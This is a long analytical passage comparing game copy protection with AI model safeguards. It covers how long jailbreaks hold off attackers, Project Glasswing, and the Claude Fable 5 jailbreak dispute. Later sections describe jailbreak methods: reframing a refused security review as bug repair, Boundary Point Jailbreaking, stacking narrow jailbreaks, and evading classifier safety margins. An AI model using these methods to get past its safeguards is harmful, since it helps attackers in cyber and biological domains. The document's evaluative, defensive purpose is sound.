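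Publishers keep their sales figures private, so for years the only numbers on how cracks affect sales came from companies that sell copy protection. Irdeto warned, in a statement that TechPowerUp reproduced, of potentially huge losses if a crack appeared within 14 days of release. It said that 12% of illegal downloads happened within a day of a cracked copy appearing. But a download isn't necessarily a lost sale, since many pirates would never have paid for the game.

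William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, made a more careful estimate in "Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games", published in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He had to infer sales from the number of new Steam reviews and the number of people playing, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

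Volckmann compared games whose protection had been cracked with similar games whose protection still held. This comparison would be misleading if crackers went for the most popular games first, since those would have sold well anyway. But he found that he couldn't predict a game's crack date from its characteristics, so he could treat the date as close to random.

According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), Volckmann estimated that a crack in the first week reduces a game's total revenue by about 20%. The estimated loss falls to about 5% for a crack after six weeks and almost nothing for one after twelve.

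Press reports give different figures for the average loss from a crack. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks. If most cracks came late and late cracks cost little, none of these figures can be the average across all cracks. They probably describe losses from early cracks. Estimates for particular crack dates are more useful to a publisher.

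Those estimates rely on reviews and player counts, which track sales only if the share of buyers who write reviews or keep playing stays about the same after a crack. These measures also don't show what each buyer paid, so discounts could distort the revenue figures. Few of the 86 games were cracked in the first weeks, so the 20% figure, which publishers care about most, rests on the least evidence. The study also ends before hypervisor bypasses existed. I expect a bypass to cost a publisher less than a full crack released on the same day, because some pirates will refuse to use it.

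### Why a few weeks were enough

A simple model explains why such short delays can be worth paying for. Call the sales that a publisher would lose to an immediate crack the sales at risk, and suppose that they decline exponentially after release with a time constant of τ weeks. A crack that arrives after d weeks comes too late to affect the sales already made, so the delay protects this share of them:

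P(d) = 1 − e^(−d/τ)

If τ is four weeks, one week of delay protects 22% of the sales at risk, six weeks protect 78%, and twelve weeks protect 95%. With 20% of total revenue at risk, a crack after six weeks would cost 4.5% of total revenue and one after twelve weeks 1%. Both are close to Volckmann's estimates, but other curves would fit three points about as well as an exponential.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the sales at risk decline.

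| Delay | τ = 4 weeks | τ = 12 weeks | τ = 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 22% | 8% | 2% |
| 6 weeks | 78% | 39% | 11% |
| 12 weeks | 95% | 63% | 21% |

Dodd's figures suggest a slower decline than Volckmann's. If a game makes half of its sales in the first two months and the rate falls exponentially, τ is about 12.5 weeks. If it makes 30%, τ is about 24 weeks. Two months of delay was therefore worth less to Insomniac than it would be to a publisher whose game fits the four-week curve. DVDs don't fit the model, because the sales at risk grew for years after the first discs came out.

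Publishers also can't choose how long a crack will take. Suppose a crack is equally likely to arrive in any week, however long the game has gone uncracked, and takes m weeks on average. The expected share of protected sales is then m/(m + τ). If m is twelve and τ is four, that is 75%, compared with 95% for a guaranteed delay of twelve weeks. The share is lower because some games are cracked early, when most of their sales are still to come. Unusually long delays for other games can't make up for this, because few sales remain after twelve weeks.

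The same model can be used to estimate roughly what the bypass of *Resident Evil Requiem* might have cost the publisher. If every pirate had waited about six weeks for the full crack, the publisher would have lost roughly 5% of its revenue. If all of them had used the bypass on release day, it would have lost 20%. If a third had used the bypass and the rest had waited, it would have lost about 10%. Protection that some pirates can bypass on release day may therefore still save revenue, if the bypass is unpleasant enough to deter the others.

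### What paying customers put up with

Pirates who use a full crack avoid Denuvo's checks, but people who bought the game usually can't. According to Tom's Hardware, Denuvo limits how many computers a buyer can activate and requires them to connect to its servers periodically. If those servers shut down, games that still depend on them will stop working. Many players also blame Denuvo for stuttering and lower frame rates, which the company denies. RSM's *Studie* mentions research at the Rotterdam School of Management suggesting that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it.

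Denuvo also costs publishers money. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, describes it as a subscription that costs more the longer a game uses it, and says that publishers often quietly remove it after a couple of months. *Resident Evil Village* and *NieR: Automata* both lost it some time after release. Volckmann concluded from his results that publishers could drop the protection after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might gain some customers who strongly dislike it.

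Suppose a game would earn $100 million without piracy and would lose $20 million to an immediate crack. With a τ of four weeks, the first week of protection saves about $4.4 million, and the twelfth saves about $280,000. If fees, customer support and lost goodwill cost the publisher $250,000 a week, it should remove the protection after about twelve weeks, even if nobody has cracked the game. If someone releases a full crack sooner, the publisher has little reason to wait, because the protection then prevents little further piracy but still costs money and inconveniences customers.

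## What delay gains when the harm is misuse of a model

A publisher can remove its copy protection after twelve weeks because few sales are still at risk by then. AI developers have no comparable date, because a model that could help someone shut down a hospital's computers in its first week could probably still do so months later. Holding attackers off for a week therefore prevents a much smaller share of the total harm than it would of a publisher's lost sales.

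### Games and models compared

| | Copy protection on a game | Safeguards on an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What they protect | The publisher's sales | Public safety |
| How the value of protection changes | Most of it is gone within weeks | It stays about the same or grows |
| Repair after a break | Impossible for copies already sold | Possible while the developer controls the model |
| Reach of one break | Everyone who downloads the crack, but usually for one game | Everyone who learns the technique, for any request it works on |
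| Worst single loss | Part of one game's revenue | Possibly many deaths |

The only advantage AI developers have over Insomniac is that they can repair their safeguards after release. After Amazon's researchers reported a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic could apply the classifier to every user's requests at once, whereas Insomniac could not change the copies of *Year of the Dragon* already in people's homes.

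The most important difference between game piracy and model misuse is the size of the worst single loss. A game publisher risks its own money, and better results on other games can make up for an early crack of one. An AI developer puts other people at risk, and years without an incident would not make up for one engineered epidemic. The UK AI Security Institute found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus if they used leading AI models instead of the internet alone. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. Carrying out a protocol is much harder than writing one, but the result suggests that novices could get real help with the early stages of a very harmful project.

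### One week out of a year

Suppose a developer never fixes a jailbreak that exposes its model to misuse, and the risk is the same in every week of a year's deployment. If the safeguards hold for the first week, they remove one fifty-second of the year's risk, or 1.9%. For a game with a time constant of four weeks, a week of protection saved 22% of the sales at risk.

The first week counts for even less if the risk grows. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long they take a human. The length of task that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the risk doubled every g months, a delay of d months would remove this share of the total risk over T months:

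(2^(d/g) − 1) / (2^(T/g) − 1)

| Delay | Game sales protected (τ = 4 weeks) | Misuse risk removed, if constant | Misuse risk removed, if it doubles every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 22% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 6 weeks | 78% | 12% | 6% |
| 12 weeks | 95% | 23% | 12% |

The last column is only an illustration. The trend describes successive models, whereas a safety case usually covers one. The ability to do longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into harm. But an unchanged model can become more dangerous too, as more people use it or as computing gets cheaper. In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours when the researchers let it process two million tokens (short pieces of text), and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million.

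Even 1.9% may be too high, because it is right only if attackers who are ready in the first week give up. Delay works on game players because the impatient ones can buy the game. An attacker can wait for somebody else's jailbreak and carry out the same attack later. In the uplift model by Clymer and colleagues, attackers give up because of the extra work, but waiting for a public jailbreak takes no extra work. A model that goes several weeks without being jailbroken may therefore be almost as dangerous over its lifetime as one jailbroken on the first day.

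### A head start for defenders

Delay helps much more if people use the time to finish something that makes the eventual break less harmful. Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to do this so far. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build complete attacks by itself. Instead of releasing it publicly, Anthropic gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws in it before attackers had a similar model.

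Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better methods of directing the models and filtering out false alarms, not to Mythos Preview alone.

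Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has fared worse. Anthropic scans it with Mythos Preview and other Claude models and reports flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many of these flaws the maintainers had patched by late May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
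|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received more than six new reports for every flaw they patched. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. Writing patches explains only part of the backlog, since Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. People also have to check each report, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer because they couldn't keep up. By November, Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

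The backlog looks worse than it is, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl. He received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low-severity. Such reports may need no security patch, but they take time that maintainers could spend on the dangerous ones.

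Critics disagree with Anthropic about how much the project has achieved. In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic says it follows the industry's custom of keeping a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch, to give users time to update. That doesn't explain the November figures, because many of the reports were more than 90 days old by then.

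*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reports only 217 fixes, 15 of them added since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 figure includes patches by maintainers who never replied. Neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products, so outsiders can't measure what may be the most successful part of the project.

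VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and argues that the danger was exaggerated. But the number of attacks alone can't settle the question, because there would also be few attacks if a head start had let defenders repair the flaws first.

The head start lasted four or five months at most, by Anthropic's own account. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived, referring to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Mozilla had made good use of the time, but many volunteers hadn't. Companies that repair their own code can also move fast. In three weeks last spring, Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with the help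 of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, from June, describes plans to gradually shift the project's support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

Installation matters because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model found the flaws and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 in computing each. An attacker could have used them to read the files of anyone who opened a malicious web page. A developer that wants to delay attackers until defenders are ready should therefore count installed fixes rather than published ones.

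### When other models catch up

A head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most likely source because their developers can't refuse anyone access. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026, AISI estimates that the best of them trail closed models by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model in the study, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

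Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newer estimate, based on GLM-5.3. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was about as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. That would contradict Anthropic's judgement that models comparable to Mythos Preview were already available, and the head start may have been longer than Anthropic thinks.

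For general ability, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months for October 2025, so open-weight models don't seem to be catching up in every respect. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be more reliable. A cautious developer would still plan for four months, because overestimating the lag would leave defenders with less time than they expected.

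As with OpenAI's moving baseline, the first developer's safety case gets stronger once others catch up, even though the world is no safer. Suppose expected harm from cyberattacks is 1 unit a year without capable AI models and 5 units a year when people can easily misuse one. The first such model has an uplift of 5 − 1 = 4. Then someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Expected harm stays at 5, and would be 5 even if the first developer withdrew its model, so the first model's uplift is now 5 − 5 = 0. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could truthfully claim that its own model added no risk beyond the other's, although the two together had added 4 units.

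The extra risk from a single model can therefore run out, as game sales do. If that risk is constant for 26 weeks and other models then catch up, one week of delay removes 3.8% of it and 26 weeks remove it all. This is a good argument for delay as a way to reduce the risk the developer itself adds. The public also gains 26 weeks of lower risk, but it faces the full danger afterwards unless someone has used the time to prepare.

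### Institutions and physical defences

Some defences against cyberattacks work even before anyone has patched a flaw. Anthropic recommends safer default settings for networks, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help defenders notice an intruder. These measures aren't new, but organisations often need time to put them in place. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

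Governments can also use a delay to build institutions. In June 2026, a US executive order set up a clearinghouse where government agencies handle information about software flaws, and Anthropic promised to take part. The clearinghouse might help with the backlog of unchecked reports. Its creation is evidence that governments have begun to adapt, but not that hospitals or power companies have become harder to attack.

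Biological defences usually take longer than software patches. Even the exceptionally fast work on COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation in a Western country. Better ventilation and disease surveillance take years to spread. A vaccine also protects nobody until it is finished, whereas a round of software patches helps even when it is incomplete. A delay of a few months would therefore help only if it allowed a project that was already well advanced to finish.

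### Open weights as the sold disc

A developer that publishes a model's weights, like a film studio that has sold a DVD, can't fix the copies people have, see what they do with them or take them back. AISI notes that the developer loses these options permanently. Only one person needs the skill to remove the model's refusals, because others can download the altered copy.

A jailbroken model is in one respect worse than a copied film disc, because the copy only reduces sales of that film, while the model keeps all its abilities and people can adapt it to new uses. The developer may put stronger safeguards on its next model, but attackers can keep using the old one. The old model becomes less dangerous only as defenders repair the flaws attackers can find with it, or as other defences improve.

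Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

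Open weights also help defenders, who can run a model privately and adapt it to their own systems. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. Delangue may be right about companies with strong security teams, but the backlog in open-source software suggests that many defenders lack people to act on what a model finds. A longer delay before release would help them more than another model that finds flaws.

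### A test for claims about delay

A developer that cites delay as evidence of safety should say what the delay is for, how long that will take, and why the safeguards will last that long. For example, it might want to give browser makers 90 days to fix serious flaws and get the updates to users. It could then track how many users were still exposed, and would have to explain what it would do if the safeguards broke on day 30.

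The developer would also need a large margin of safety. Suppose that a serious jailbreak is equally likely to appear on any day, however long the safeguards have already held. If safeguards last 90 days on average, the chance that they survive a 90-day period is e^(−90/90), or 37%. For a 90% chance, they would have to last about 854 days on average, or well over two years. Defenders lose less from an early break if they repair the most dangerous flaws first, since each repair already installed still helps.

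AISI's testers often found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks on GPT-5.6 within hours, so a developer would need strong evidence to promise that refusals and classifiers will give defenders a useful head start. During Glasswing's first two months, the head start didn't depend on these safeguards, because Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public. In May 2026, the company wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5 with new classifiers, and from then on the head start depended partly on how well those classifiers worked.

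Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough for some safety testing but far too short to give defenders a useful head start. It barely covered the average time to patch one serious flaw and left users almost no time to install the patch. Z.ai could not extend the delay once the weights were public.

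## How much a break gives an attacker: the Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic eventually accepted that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of the model's safeguards, but it disagreed with the US government about whether the answers the researchers got would help an attacker do anything new.

### From release to suspension in three days

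Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. That day, it also gave a small group of approved organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and the government had not objected.

When Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak that week, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By the end of the month, Anthropic was calling any technique that bypasses a safeguard a jailbreak and judging its usefulness separately. This makes cases like Amazon's easier to discuss.

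On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday, June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

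The government didn't explain the threat in its letter, but officials gave reporters their reasons. White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. An official added that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

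A source at Anthropic described the day differently, saying the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and disclosed nothing more about the threat. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company. The government and Anthropic were already in a legal dispute over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models, but Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness.

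Two weeks of joint review followed. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress", according to *Fable’s return and fallout*, and the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique but also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and found both extraordinarily strong.

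### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report at the time. Anthropic chose her and sent her the report, though she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did much of the same work when the researchers presented it as ordinary repair. They then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

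Moussouris considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. She argued that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Other security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but they hadn't read the report, so their signatures are little evidence of what the jailbreak unlocked.

On the day of the suspension, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic's fuller account on June 30 added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

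These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because success on an easy problem doesn't show whether a jailbreak also unlocks a model's rarer abilities. Testing that would mean trying the technique on flaws that Fable 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it describes no such test. The government had reason to ask about this, since its concern was the strength of the model behind the safeguard, but it also published no evidence that the technique unlocked those abilities.

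### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that Amazon had got through only the outermost part of its defences. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and real danger begins at 80. If the classifier blocks everything from 50 upwards, a trick that lowers scores by 20 points will let through only requests that would have scored between 50 and 70, which are harmless. An attacker needs a trick that lowers scores by more than 30 points to get anything dangerous through. However, the classifier also blocks ordinary users' harmless requests that score between 50 and 80.

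| Kind of break | What it unlocks | What Anthropic expected in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless | Many |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Some |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | None known yet for Fable 5 |

Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the first row, but the margin works less well for finding software flaws than for most other tasks. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited (such as building ransomware), high-risk, low-risk and benign. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and high-risk if other widely available models can't easily do so. A request to repair a file looks the same whether the file contains a textbook mistake or a flaw that only Fable 5 would find. A classifier that also reads the answer has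 more information, but it still has to determine how hard the flaw was to find. The same technique could therefore be a minor break on one file and a harmful one on another.

A wide margin also lets a developer release a model before its classifiers are precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the rules to let more harmless biology through. A developer that narrows the margin this way should retest old minor jailbreaks, because a trick that used to get only harmless requests past the classifier may now work for dangerous ones.

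### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a common scale for companies and governments to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It published an early draft in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only cybersecurity and scores each technique on four axes.

| Axis | Question | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
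|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond existing tools? | Other tools do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets does it work on? | A single flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

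The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level if, for example, a single output is exceptionally dangerous or no quick repair exists, but they may not lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces the kind of database attack taught in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

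Anthropic's most instructive example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model just before then and got it to find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe, because no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets the same answer today adds no capability and rates CJS-0.

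Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain too, and so CJS-0 overall. But the scale probably would not have settled the dispute, because an official could have accepted all four axes and still scored the gain by what the technique might make possible on harder code.

### Scorers and baselines

The companies drafting the scale also build the models it will be used on. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software vendors keeping their own register of how serious their flaws are, and favors giving the job to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The author has a stake in the outcome, having helped found an AI scoring project at OWASP, but the objection is sound. In June, Anthropic rated the capability gain as zero while its chance of getting its best product back depended partly on that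 rating. An outside assessor could have repeated the comparison with weaker models and added harder problems.

Resilient Cyber also draws on the history of CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. Federal agencies long used it to decide what to repair first, although it doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected system is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced it for that purpose. The four CJS axes don't record active exploitation either, though Anthropic says it would respond at once to a jailbreak that someone was using to attack a power grid. Resilient Cyber argues that scores should reflect what a jailbroken model can reach, such as a company's live systems. That access matters less for deliberate misuse, since attackers can connect the model to whatever tools they like.

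Because the axes are added together, a public, easy technique that gives attackers a small gain could score as high as a secret one that gives experts a very large gain. Assessors can raise the secret technique's score, but only if they recognise the danger themselves.

The moving baseline makes sense for prioritizing repairs, because engineers shouldn't spend time blocking information that anyone can get from a scanner. But as with OpenAI's baseline for added risk, a developer's record of severe jailbreaks could improve merely because a competitor released something dangerous.

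### Many small breaks

The 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 that 0DIN counted could together amount to one large break, depending on how much they overlap. Suppose each works on 20% of an attacker's requests. If they all work on the same 20%, 11 are no better than one. If each works on an independent, random 20%, the share of requests on which at least one works is 1 − 0.8^11, or 91%. That would pass FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, even though each technique is narrow. Blocking one of the 11 would lower the share only to 89%.

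The draft scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's score when combining it with other known jailbreaks produces something materially worse. They can do this only for techniques they know about, and attackers don't report theirs. A developer can reduce the problem by testing all the jailbreaks it knows of against one set of dangerous requests and reporting the share of requests that at least one jailbreak unlocks. Amazon's technique would add to that share only if it unlocked a request that the others didn't.

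Small breaks can also add up within a single project. An attacker may need one narrow jailbreak for the first step, another for the fifth and only harmless questions in between. Rating each jailbreak separately would miss this, so a red team has to attempt the whole project to measure the danger.

### How good jailbroken answers are

How much capability an attacker gains also depends on whether the jailbroken model still works properly. To test this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then applied eight known jailbreaks and marked the models' answers. Every jailbreak got models to answer mathematics questions they had been trained to refuse, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would often have received wrong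 answers.

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in the strongest models. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models with five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. More capable models can work through a complicated disguise and still have enough ability left to answer the question.

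The fall from 92% to 7.7% isn't a measured trend, because the two papers used different models and jailbreaks, and the first figure is a worst case while the second is an average. The comparison among Claude models is more direct, but Zhu and colleagues may slightly understate the loss. They tried ten wordings of each question and kept the best score, whereas an attacker without the answers couldn't be sure which wording worked best.

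The loss was larger on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 carried out a task over many steps. Small losses can compound over a long task. If a project has 20 steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it completes them all without an error 36% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, it completes them all only 7% of the time. But attackers can check results and try again, especially in hacking, where a failed exploit is obvious. On CyberGym, OpenAI's best jailbreak hardly reduced GPT-5.6's performance.

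Attackers can also choose a jailbreak that is better than average. Zhu and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method introduced by Davies and colleagues, against the classifiers on three Claude models. It got 92 to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Versions that fooled the classifier more thoroughly didn't make the answers worse. A safety margin offers little protection against a technique that can make a dangerous request look almost arbitrarily safe. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for the strongest models not rely on jailbreaks making answers worse.

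### Novices in a laboratory

People can get a correct answer from a model and still be unable to act on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half had only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, which is roughly the access a jailbreak past the classifiers would give.

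Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often recommended the wrong reagents or DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. 68.8% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, though this difference could be due to chance. AI users also tended to get further through the tasks. Combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

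So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

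One of the models was Claude Opus 4, which had more than doubled people's scores in Anthropic's planning trial. A model can evidently improve a plan much more than it improves a novice's ability to carry it out. For a safety case in biology, this is the best available evidence that jailbreaks of mid-2025 models gave novices limited practical help. It is much weaker evidence about newer models or people with laboratory experience. It doesn't apply to cyberattacks, where a capable model can do much of the work itself and the attacker needs no manual skill.

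### Will attackers just use the weakest model?

Anthropic's main defence in June was that anyone could have got the same answers elsewhere. More generally, the argument is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse, so a jailbreak of a better-protected one adds nothing. This was right about the flaws in Amazon's report, because Anthropic checked that other models could find them, but it can't be right about tasks that no other available model can do. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions, so an attacker with a hard problem has reason to jailbreak the stronger model instead of using the weaker one.

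The administration reasoned similarly when it said that only Mythos-level models were a threat. Both sides judged a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools, but they disagreed about whether Amazon's added anything.

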